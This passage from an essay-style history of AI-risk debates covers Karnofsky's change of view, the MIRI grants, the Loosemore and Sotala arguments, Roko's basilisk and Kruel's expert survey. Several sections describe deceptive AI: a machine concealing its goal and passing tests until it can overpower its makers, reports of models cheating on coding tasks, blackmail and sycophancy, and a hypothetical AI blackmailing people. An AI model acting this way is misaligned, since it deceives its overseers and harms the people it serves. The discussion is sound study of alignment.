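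Karnofsky said these points about the experts' silence were the most important reason he changed his mind. He gave less weight to what he had learned about deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and about reinforcement learning. Such systems seemed very hard to inspect, and reinforcement learning might make a good agent much easier to build than a good tool. He had recognized both possibilities before but thought them unlikely. At this point he links to a comment under Yudkowsky's 2012 reply but doesn't mention the reply itself.

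Karnofsky had also grown more positive about speculative projects in general and about effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do as much good as possible. He used to believe that ideas rarely succeed unless people can test them and adjust to the results. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science weakened that belief. He was struck by how many of Jeremy Bentham's moral views look right today, although Bentham reached them by fairly simple logic and many people found them repugnant.

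Finally, he thought MIRI had improved its operations and become more focused. MIRI had more control over this cause than over the others, but it had begun its main management reforms before his critique.

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed that the value alignment problem was a real risk, and that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on it. This was not quite what he had told Jaan Tallinn would persuade him. He decided that the experts he had been waiting for did not exist, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. This was a good reason to stop treating the experts' silence as evidence against MIRI, but a weaker reason to believe MIRI, because researchers who have never thought about a danger cannot confirm it either. Karnofsky called his reasons "far from conclusive" and said he would not necessarily consider a reader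 unreasonable for holding his earlier views.

### Two recorded conversations

MIRI recorded and transcribed two long conversations with Karnofsky while he was changing his mind. These records are useful because people who explain a change of mind years later can easily make it sound tidier than it was.

Karnofsky called the first meeting, on 27 October 2013. He had often complained about MIRI's strategy with Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there, but he admitted he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI. Once all five participants were happy with a summary of their disagreements, MIRI (2014) published it with a 62-page transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

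Karnofsky was still arguing for tool AI. He said people should not try to make an AI friendly until better AI could help, which might make the work orders of magnitude easier. Without that help, he thought the odds of success were "basically zero". Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast to leave time for the work, and that an AI able to help a great deal might not be safe.

Karnofsky granted one "good argument" against his idea: people might need a second intelligent system to explain the tool's reasoning, and that system might manipulate them. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in his 2012 reply, so the reply may have had some effect. But Karnofsky said these were only possibilities, and that MIRI should still be discussing tools much more than it did.

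The 2012 exchange had also left some misunderstandings. Amodei was surprised to hear that Yudkowsky thought a question-answering AI without goals was possible and could even be safe. Yudkowsky just thought it would take about 50 years longer to build than Friendly AI. Yudkowsky also offered "Holden's Google Maps AGI" as an example of a silly proposal for Friendly AI. Karnofsky protested that he had never proposed building it and had only said the approach deserved more attention.

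Yudkowsky also reused the smiley-face example that had offended Bill Hibbard. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible, for much the same reason as Hibbard. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers would have misunderstood, not the AI, because they had seen the AI make people happy thousands of times without knowing what its goal was.

The exchange about academics best shows how Karnofsky changed his mind. Yudkowsky complained that people who invented theories of Friendly AI never asked how those theories could fail. Karnofsky said this sounded like a world where people didn't take the subject seriously or think about it very hard. In May 2012 he had imagined experts with strong arguments they weren't bothering to make, but seventeen months later he was describing people who had hardly thought about the question. This supports his later statement that his view began to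 shift after he moved to San Francisco.

Karnofsky wanted MIRI to put less effort into attracting mathematicians and more into persuading machine learning researchers, until Friendly AI became a field "like string theory". He and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Their view seems hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's later statement that he would have strongly predicted a bad reception for *Superintelligence* among AI researchers. Perhaps he thought they would rally only after someone they respected had convinced them, or he may have remembered being more surprised than he was.

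Karnofsky's second conversation, on 16 January 2014, was with only Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) includes his summary of it. For much of the first nine pages of the transcript, the three were discovering that they meant different things by "existential risk". Karnofsky meant events that would wipe out humanity more or less at once, while the other two included anything that left humanity far short of its potential.

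Karnofsky said that he and Yudkowsky still did not "see eye to eye on AI", but he already thought that existential risks looked neglected and had nowhere near enough funding. Yudkowsky asked how much money he would need to control before he started funding work on dangers such as bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI. Karnofsky answered that it was less than Good Ventures, the foundation that GiveWell advised, already had. So he was willing to fund work on these risks before he agreed with MIRI about AI.

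Before the conversation, Karnofsky had met many people who cited Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" to show that existential risk mattered more than anything else. He thought they were falling for a version of Pascal's Mugging, because the essay leaves out whether anyone is already dealing with the risks. Yudkowsky endorsed this objection and suggested a joint statement, and all three agreed that multiplying huge payoffs by tiny probabilities was not the best way to decide. In 2016 Karnofsky cited the conversation as one that had shown him that key staff at MIRI and FHI did not rely on tiny probabilities, and could usually argue that the scenarios they feared had at least a 1 or 10 per cent chance. The institute's staff had told him as much in 2011, but apparently this carried little weight with him until he heard them reason about it at length.

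### The grants to MIRI

Karnofsky had changed his view of the danger, but he still did not admire MIRI's research. Before the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for some of its best recent work and received five papers and results. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth was about how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself.

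Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah took part in the review as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, by then a programme officer there, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

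The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The outside reviewer of the paper on self-reasoning programs, however, thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Its advisers largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky had changed his mind about the danger, but his organization's advisers were now criticizing MIRI's theory much as he had in 2012.

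The review had limits. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against MIRI's approach in 2013. Christiano had worked with MIRI and tended to be the most optimistic adviser, though he had thought about these problems the longest. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid papers Christiano had helped write. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. If that is right, the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence against the research, but a donor has no obvious way to check whether the research is good.

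Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It settled on $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget and its largest grant to date. It gave the grant partly because MIRI had been writing in depth about the value alignment problem since 2001, when very few others were. Open Philanthropy also wanted more researchers in the field, including some with unusually pessimistic views, and thought MIRI deserved something for the time its staff had spent on the review. But it publicly doubted the value of the work the grant would mostly fund, and it believed MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

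In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to one very positive review by an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. The review covered logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. MIRI had presented this result in person in 2016, before it was ready to publish. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

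Five years after Karnofsky complained about MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements, a single impressive endorsement helped raise MIRI's annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) reports a further $2,652,500 over two years and describes the basic pros and cons as much the same as before.

### Karnofsky at Anthropic

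Karnofsky joined Amodei's company, Anthropic, in 2025. In an interview that July, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rated humanity's handling of AI "pretty close to a 0" on a scale of 0 to 10. He gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if people stayed reckless. He would like AI progress to be slower, but he thinks it would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his fears left the industry. Rivals who don't believe in the risks, or don't care about them, would take over the money and much of the talent. He argues that a leading company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy.

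At Anthropic, Karnofsky led development of the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company replaced some firm commitments with goals, arguing that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in February in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and expected it to upset some people.

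In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the policy change as a matter of trust and asked whether Anthropic had broken its promises, though he noted that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. On LessWrong, a commenter under Karnofsky's post complained that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as an explicit commitment, but excused Karnofsky because his own statements had seemed consistent over time. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

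These critics objected to what Karnofsky did with his belief in the danger. An older suspicion was that he had adopted the belief from his friends, and he raised it himself in 2016. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, formerly of FHI, who was the main investigator for the first MIRI grant. Dewey, who also worked on the grant, had been a MIRI research associate. Karnofsky was likely to get a sympathetic account of MIRI's views from them. But Amodei and Steinhardt, who had argued on his side in 2013, were sceptical of MIRI, and if Karnofsky had only wanted to fit in, he would be unlikely to have approved such a cool public assessment of its work.

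Karnofsky has a much clearer conflict of interest now. His wife is a co-founder and president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, and 80,000 Hours observed that nobody could have seen him as independent wherever he worked. This is a reason to be cautious about his case for staying in the AI race, but it cannot explain why he changed his mind about the danger between 2012 and 2015, because Anthropic was founded in 2021.

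## Did any critic change the argument itself?

Holden Karnofsky changed his mind largely because the rebuttals he expected from AI researchers never appeared. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, did publish one. It did not change the institute's position, but it helped persuade Kaj Sotala, who had done research for the institute, to give up the strongest form of the institute's argument.

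Loosemore agreed with the institute on many points. In 2012 he and Ben Goertzel published a chapter called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable". But he rejected the claim that an AI designed to be kind to people would probably end up doing something monstrous to them.

### Too confused to be dangerous

In November 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus warned in the New Yorker that an all-powerful computer whose goal was to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. The institute used similar examples. Its FAQ described a machine that rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars, and Yudkowsky used the smiley-face example that annoyed Bill Hibbard.

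Loosemore answered in "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", an article for IEET. He argued that a machine unable to tell pleasing people from drugging them would be just as confused about everything else, and so would never become powerful. It might not realize that a million amps would burn out its own circuits, or know which end of a weapon to point at the enemy.

There are two objections here. The first, which Hibbard had also made, is that a superintelligent machine would know what its makers meant. The second is that a machine that misread this instruction so badly would have misread many others earlier, so its makers would have noticed while it was still harmless. The second objection is harder to answer because it depends more on how people develop software than on what a superintelligence would be like.

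### The genie that understands

Rob Bensinger, later a prominent member of MIRI's staff, replied in the 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He accepted that a superintelligence would understand a wish, probably better than the person making it, but denied that it would therefore want to grant the wish. Muehlhauser had made the same point to Hibbard the year before. MIRI's technical agenda later gave the example of contraceptives, which people use even though they know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

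Bensinger objected that the obvious remedy, telling the machine to do what people mean, gets the order of events wrong. Programmers write a "seed", an early program that later improves itself into a superintelligence. The seed may not be clever enough to work out what "do what I mean" means, so the programmers have to spell it out in code, using whatever understanding of meaning and value they have at the time. If they get it slightly wrong, the machine will eventually understand their mistake perfectly but have no motive to correct it. They cannot ask the superintelligence for help, because they have to write the seed first.

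Bensinger also doubted that teaching a machine what sentences mean would be easier than teaching it values, since meaning might be ten thousand separate problems. He expected AGI to arrive before anyone had solved either, partly because intelligence helps with nearly every goal and friendliness to people helps with hardly any.

This deals with the objection that a superintelligence would know what people meant. A comment under the essay supplied the further step needed to answer the objection about testing. Suppose a machine wants its makers to press a reward button, and they press it whenever the machine behaves well. While the machine is weak, it gets the button pressed by behaving well. Near human intelligence, it has a reason to hide what it wants, so it tells its makers that the training has made it moral. Once it can overpower them, it turns all available matter into reward-button circuits.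 The machine is never confused, and it passes every test until it can overpower its makers.

Loosemore's objection works well against the usual version of the dopamine drip scenario, in which a machine makes an absurd mistake, but much less well against a machine that conceals its goal.

Loosemore and Bensinger never agreed on what they were arguing about. Loosemore thought Bensinger was answering a claim he had not made. By Loosemore's account, the conversation was productive until Yudkowsky intervened with a personal attack, and Loosemore then ended it. LessWrong readers voted down comments by both Loosemore and Yudkowsky.

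### The doctrine of infallibility

Loosemore set out his case more formally in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), presented at a symposium at Stanford that March. He argued that the frightening examples all assume one kind of machine, which he called Canonical Logical AI. It stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements, reasons from them by logic, and chooses whatever action has the highest expected utility. He thought that people who wrote about such machines also gave them a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning that once the machine has reached a conclusion, no evidence can make it treat its own reasoning as possibly mistaken.

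Loosemore argued that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague at the edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error, it would have every reason to believe them. He concluded that a machine with this doctrine built in would notice that the doctrine contradicted what it knew, and would redesign itself.

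He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, which is closer to a neural network. A large number of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once, so no single badly worded goal can misdirect the whole system. He pointed out that nobody had built a Canonical Logical AI with general intelligence, while about seven billion people already existed as swarm relaxation intelligences. However, human behavior is not entirely reassuring evidence that such minds are safe.

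In 2015 Loosemore posted a longer version on LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. It spelled out the objection about testing, arguing that an AI that ignored overwhelming evidence against the dopamine plan had probably "spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt" and could hardly have become superintelligent. He also attacked one of Yudkowsky's examples, in which an AI that is supposed to satisfy its programmers rewires their brains so that they approve of its plans. Loosemore asked why the AI did not check with them first. He thought it would skip the check only if its designers had put efficiency above everything else, and that they could easily avoid doing so.

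One reader replied with a simple case. Suppose the programmers write a definition of benevolence, B001, and build a machine to maximize it. The machine may well realize that they would have preferred another definition, B002, but the reader asked why it would switch. Loosemore answered that the reader was only repeating the standard argument, which his paper had already demolished. But the paper had not dealt with a machine that does not think itself infallible and agrees that its makers blundered, but does not have the goal of correcting the blunder.

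Another reader suggested that Loosemore was objecting to infallible goals, not infallible reasoning. In the same discussion, Loosemore granted that certain planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour he had called absurd. This didn't worry him, because he thought such a system would behave incoherently throughout its development and never learn enough to outsmart anyone. This was a much better disagreement than the original one, because it was now about whether a machine with a badly chosen goal could become very intelligent, a question people could hope to answer by building and studying machines.

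### What Sotala gave up

Sotala had close ties to the institute. His AI Alignment Forum profile mentions past research for MIRI, and he had written the analysis in the Hanson-Yudkowsky book. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, published on his blog in October 2015 and on IEET's site in November, he counted himself among the people at the institute who had argued for the claim he was now withdrawing. He said he finally understood Loosemore's point after long discussions in a Facebook group on AI safety.

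Sotala explained it with an example. A programmer asks an AI to put a red block on a green block, turn off the lights and write a sonnet, and it does all three. The programmer asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the AI answers that it wouldn't scan. To do this, it must already know a lot about what the programmer intends. An AI that ignored context as completely as the dopamine plan requires would write a sonnet when asked to stack the blocks, and move the blocks around when asked to turn off the lights.

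Sotala agreed that many of the standard thought experiments were misleading in this way. He still found them useful for showing laymen that no short rule captures what people value. But AI researchers mostly knew this already, because it is true of concepts in general.

He then went back to "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics", a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm that Loosemore had criticized, and found that it conflated two claims. The Indifference Thesis holds that an AI can harm people without being hostile, because it doesn't care about some of the things they care about. People treat ants this way when they pave over a nest. The Difficulty Thesis holds that it is very hard to make an AI care about human values in the right way, so even people who take strong precautions may fail.

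Sotala thought the 2012 paper supported the Indifference Thesis reasonably well but not the Difficulty Thesis. He argued that an AI that took its instructions so literally would have failed its tests, and that nobody can program a sentence like "maximize human happiness" directly into a machine. He announced his article in the LessWrong post *New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety*, where he admitted that he had read drafts of the 2012 paper and missed the flaw.

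Sotala now defended only what he called the Weak Difficulty Thesis, that human values are harder to learn and internalize than most other concepts, so an otherwise intelligent AI might end up acting on different ones. Loosemore was only one reason for the retreat. Sotala still believed that human values are complex, but machine learning had made him less sure that the complexity was much of an obstacle. A program trained on a fairly simple task, such as judging whether English sentences are valid, picks up many of the world's regularities as a side effect.

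Even the weak thesis needs some reason why an AI that learned from the same data as people might come to different values. Sotala suggested three possibilities:

- Humans may have a source of information that the AI lacks, such as emotional empathy. He had spoken to someone very high on the psychopathy spectrum who believed until a rather late age that crying was a deliberate tactic for getting sympathy. This person had been popular, even charismatic, all the same.
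- Many people may behave decently only because others hold them to account. An AI might learn to give the right answers while it was weak and drop the habit when it became powerful.
- Human values may depend on human needs. An AI that does not eat might change its mind about the lives of cows much faster than people who enjoy meat.

The psychopathy example and the point about accountability repeat much of Bensinger's argument, since in both cases good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of motives. But Sotala had become much more hopeful. Some of MIRI's writings, including his own, had seemed to imply that humanity's brightest minds would very probably fail even with the utmost care. He now thought they would probably succeed if they were cautious and took the problem seriously.

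Goertzel said it felt good to be discussing "actually meaningful issues". Another reader objected that Sotala was repeating Loosemore's mistake, because an AI could understand an intention perfectly without being motivated to act on it. Sotala replied that he knew this and had left it outside the scope of the article.

Another reader brought up an image program that had labelled a leopard-print sofa as a leopard but seemed to perform well otherwise. This is also a problem for Loosemore, whose argument assumes that an AI with one bizarre misconception would have many.

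Loosemore changed Sotala's written argument, and the change is traceable because Sotala named him and said exactly what he accepted. Loosemore also prompted Bensinger's essay, the source of one of the best-known slogans on the institute's side. His effect on MIRI's formal papers is much harder to find. Soares begins *The Value Learning Problem* by saying that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", and that the programming may match people's intentions poorly. In its technical agenda, MIRI did say that a machine must be built to pursue its makers' goals and not just to work them out, but it cited Nick Bostrom for this.

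### What did the early texts claim?

Language models revived the old argument because they understand most of what people ask for. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI should therefore consider the problem easier than it used to. He said MIRI had described two hard problems: writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and making an AI care about maximizing it. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could usually give a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome was good, so the first problem now looked much easier. Barnett did not accuse MIRI of having believed that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

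Whether any critic changed the argument depends largely on how one reads Yudkowsky's early essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It describes an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until it gets the result its user specified. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be farther from the building's centre. The device can do that without keeping her alive. A button for cancelling bad outcomes doesn't help, because a burning beam can crush the user before he presses it. Yudkowsky concluded that "no wish is safe."

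Barnett took this to mean that it is hard to put everything a person wants into a wish. He also cited a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. In 2010, Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to someone who wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

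Yudkowsky rejected Barnett's reading in the comments on the post. He said that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, and the complexity of human wishes mattered because it made that harder. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine but are not the obstacle to building it. He admitted that MIRI had not expected GPT-4, and so had not worded its explanations to prevent Barnett's reading. Barnett replied that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was attacking.

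Both men had a reasonable argument. Bensinger's essay, ten years earlier, had said explicitly that a superintelligence would understand and not care, so Yudkowsky did not invent the distinction to account for GPT-4. But the essay also relied on the seed AI being too simple to understand an instruction in plain English. That turned out to be wrong for language models, which could understand such instructions without being superintelligent. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted this and called it "an update to some of our models of AI".

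People still dispute how much this helps. One reader suggested that a programmer could now point an AI at human values with a few lines of code that ask GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his view. Another objected that a few lines of code could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a model can contain the understanding itself and use it in every decision, while a stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the context. But in both cases someone still has to make the AI act on the answer.

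The discussion also produced a better version of Bensinger's point. A machine with false beliefs about chemistry or economics will make mistakes, and events will correct it, but a machine that cares about the wrong thing can still predict the world accurately. Opponents replied that training can correct both problems, because developers can penalize bad choices as easily as wrong answers. That seems right for behaviour the developers can see and judge, but it is less convincing for a machine that behaves well because it knows they are watching.

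A year later, Barnett still stood by the post but said he had worded it carelessly. He restated his main point more simply, saying that around 2015 many people on LessWrong had expected an AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean.

### Could any evidence count against it?

Barnett then made the broader charge that no evidence could refute MIRI's case. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to anticipate language models that were easy to make friendly, then insisted that their theory had been compatible with such models all along. They called this method closer to theology than to science. They had a stake in the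 answer, since by their own account their critics were telling them that their work would destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. In their best example, Barnett and colleagues replied that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

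The comparison with colleagues leaves out people's long experience of human motives, including what people do when nobody is watching. They have far less experience of AI. But the complaint is partly fair. If a theory predicts that a dangerous AI will behave well until it is powerful, its defenders need to say how much good and bad behaviour they expected before they dismiss the good as irrelevant and count the bad as confirmation.

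Yudkowsky and Soares offered some evidence of bad behaviour, including a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, other Claude behaviour such as blackmail, and a version of ChatGPT that became extremely sycophantic. Barnett and colleagues dismissed all of it as human behaviour, not the "alien drives" the book predicts. This makes their own view hard to refute as well, because humans have done nearly everything bad that an AI might do. An AI also doesn't need alien motives to be dangerous. As one reader pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be a serious threat.

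Another reader defended arguing from logic on the grounds that some dangers may not appear until AIs are very capable, so the lack of examples in weaker systems proves little. This is a reasonable argument for taking the danger seriously, but not for being nearly certain of it.

At least one person who sided with MIRI in 2023 said what would change his mind. Vojta Kovarik wrote under Barnett's post that current language models care about people's preferences, and that the real question was whether powerful AIs would do so robustly. He would become more hopeful if developers could make a model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, without extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

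## When did answering online opponents make things worse?

Richard Loosemore's quarrel with the institute's supporters at least led to some better arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky's much shorter quarrel with a LessWrong user called Roko, in July 2010, led mainly to bad publicity. It also alarmed another user, Alexander Kruel, who then spent years writing against the institute.

### The post Yudkowsky deleted

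Roko's post concerned the kind of AI that the institute hoped to see built, which would work out what humanity collectively wants and act on it. He argued that such an AI would want people to create it as soon as possible, and so might punish people who had known about the danger of AI but had not given all their spare income to reduce it. The threat would work best on people who had thought about it, so reading the post might itself be dangerous. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

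Such a threat would normally be pointless, because an AI can't change what people did before it existed. Roko's argument relied on an unusual decision theory of Yudkowsky's, under which two programs that know each other's code can predict each other and so cooperate without any contact. According to *Roko's Basilisk*, a page on LessWrong's wiki, Roko thought a future AI could blackmail people in the present in the same way. Other users generally rejected this, objecting that once the AI existed, punishing anyone would only waste its resources. Yudkowsky later added that the AI would do better to let people believe in the threat and never carry it out, and that nobody on Earth knows enough to make themselves vulnerable to such blackmail, even on purpose.

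Roko meant this as an objection to the institute's design. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Rob Bensinger quotes the exchange in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* because most people who have heard of the basilisk think Roko was asking for donations.

Yudkowsky replied angrily, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He said he was banning the post to keep it from giving people nightmares. Roko had said that the idea had already given someone at the institute nightmares. Yudkowsky also feared that the post might give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone who thought about them in enough detail. He then deleted the post and all its comments and banned the subject.

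Some users resented deletions on principle. One had threatened to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001 per cent if anyone censored a LessWrong post. In *How to lose 100 karma in 6 hours*, the same user announced that Yudkowsky had deleted one and that the risk had gone up as threatened. The threat was roughly the kind of blackmail Roko had described, and it had not deterred Yudkowsky.

### How the story spread

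A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added some lines about it to the LessWrong article on RationalWiki, a site that debunks pseudoscience. The editor sarcastically described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to delete it for everyone's sanity, and told readers that people on LessWrong "really do believe that".

The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's reaction. With the subject banned, LessWrong users had little chance to explain Roko's argument or say they disagreed with him, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years. Its editors expanded the lines into a separate article that described the basilisk as an argument for supporting the institute, and other websites repeated the mistake. Bensinger considered the mistake serious because using a bad argument to extort money is much worse than owning a blog where somebody once posted one.

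In June 2014 a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, repeated the claim that basilisk-like ideas had caused some readers serious distress. The next month David Auerbach wrote in Slate that LessWrong users were "freaked out" by the basilisk, without establishing how many of them believed in it. The webcomic xkcd mentioned it that November. Roko had written that one person had nightmares, but by the time the Observer covered the story, this had apparently become a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. IFLScience's later article *Roko's Basilisk* still presents the basilisk as a banned thought experiment.

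Deleting Roko's post clearly backfired. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, people often posted silly extrapolations of local ideas on LessWrong, and other users voted nearly all of them down and ignored them. Roko's post would probably have been treated the same way. Instead, Yudkowsky drew a large audience to it, and that audience heard about the deletion but hardly ever about Roko's actual objection, that an AI built to serve humanity's wishes might threaten people for the greater good.

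### What Yudkowsky said about it later

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had been shocked that Roko, who thought he had invented an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly posted it on the internet. By his account, it never occurred to him that Roko's version might be correct, but he feared that some unknown variant might work. He saw no benefit to anyone in reading about the idea, so deleting it seemed the obvious rule. He admitted that he should have made clear that he did not believe Roko.

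His comment from 2010 only partly supports this. In it, he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try such a thing would know enough to succeed. But he also described Roko as having come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", so readers could reasonably conclude that he took some version of the basilisk seriously, and by his own later account he did. They were wrong to attribute the same fear to everybody on LessWrong.

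Bensinger broadly sided with Yudkowsky but put much of the blame for the myth on the site's moderation. He argued that Yudkowsky should not have used Roko's argument to teach a loud public lesson if someone might have been able to repair it, and that there was no good reason to keep the ban if nobody could. The ban, which RationalWiki says lasted more than five years, had ended by the time Bensinger wrote this.

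One of Bensinger's readers warned against concluding that deletion always fails, because people only hear about the cases where it does. He said a program on Reddit had removed every post about Tesla from the technology section for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's deletion was different, because many people had already read the post and he had just shouted at its author in front of them. In his paper on information hazards, which LessWrong's page quotes, Bostrom advises that it is often best to carry on as if the hazard did not exist.

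The apology helped a little. Users in *Today's xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, gave Yudkowsky credit for admitting his mistake. But one pointed out that an official position hidden in comments, behind long chains of references, is less convincing than a well-formatted article, even a misleading one.

### Kruel's questionnaire

In *Breaking the vicious cycle*, a LessWrong post from November 2014, and the discussion under it, Kruel recalled the deletion as the moment he became alarmed. He had seen Yudkowsky, the community's founder, lose his temper over a "crazy post" and remove every thread that mentioned it. Other users had privately written to urge him not to discuss the idea, appealing to Yudkowsky's superior insight. Until then Kruel had been a fan, and in 2005 his homepage had linked to the institute's.

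The deletion did not turn him into an enemy immediately. In 2011 he began emailing AI researchers to ask what they thought of the risk. He was a volunteer, but the institute had seen his emails, and he asked it for help with replies. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the project from 2011 to 2013. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people who answered, including Loosemore, Pei Wang, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

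Kruel asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI about as capable as people. For the 50 per cent chance, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said 2028, while Wang and J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on giving machines a conscience, both said 2030. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, said 2050, after changing the question to when machines would do about 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people. Others would not guess. Peter Bentley of University College London called human-level intelligence "a largely meaningless phrase".

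They disagreed far more about whether such an AI could quickly make itself superhuman. Pat Hayes put the chance at zero, arguing that learning makes a machine better informed but not more intelligent. Nilsson, unlike most critics, accepted a hard takeoff, and put the chance at 50 per cent within days and 90 per cent within five years. But he gave only a 0.01 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity this century, and he was more worried about terrorists with nuclear weapons. The questions were mainly about probabilities, so his answers don't explain why he accepted a hard takeoff but did not expect a disaster.

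Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, and thought the chance of extinction within a year or so of human-level AI might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent. He had earlier won a $10,000 Singularity Institute prize, so he was hardly an outsider. Bentley thought a pot plant was more likely than AI to take over the world. David Plaisted, of the University of North Carolina, had long been surprised that people were not more concerned, though he was not yet worried himself because he thought AI was still too difficult.

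Kruel wrote to far more people than answered him, so these replies are weak evidence about the field as a whole. They are more useful for checking Holden Karnofsky's guess at the time that the experts had strong arguments they were not bothering to make. Everyone Kruel wrote to had the chance to make those arguments, and the published answers contain more doubts and dismissals than developed arguments. However, busy people replying to a stranger's email may not have given their best arguments.

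### How the forum treated the answers

LessWrong readers worried that Kruel's questions would do harm. In the comments on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #2*, one warned that they might mainly make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments about risk. In response, Kruel replaced "human-level" with a list of skills such as science and programming, and stopped asking whether people should make AI "provably friendly" first. A reader of *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #3* thought the new wording had improved the answers a lot.

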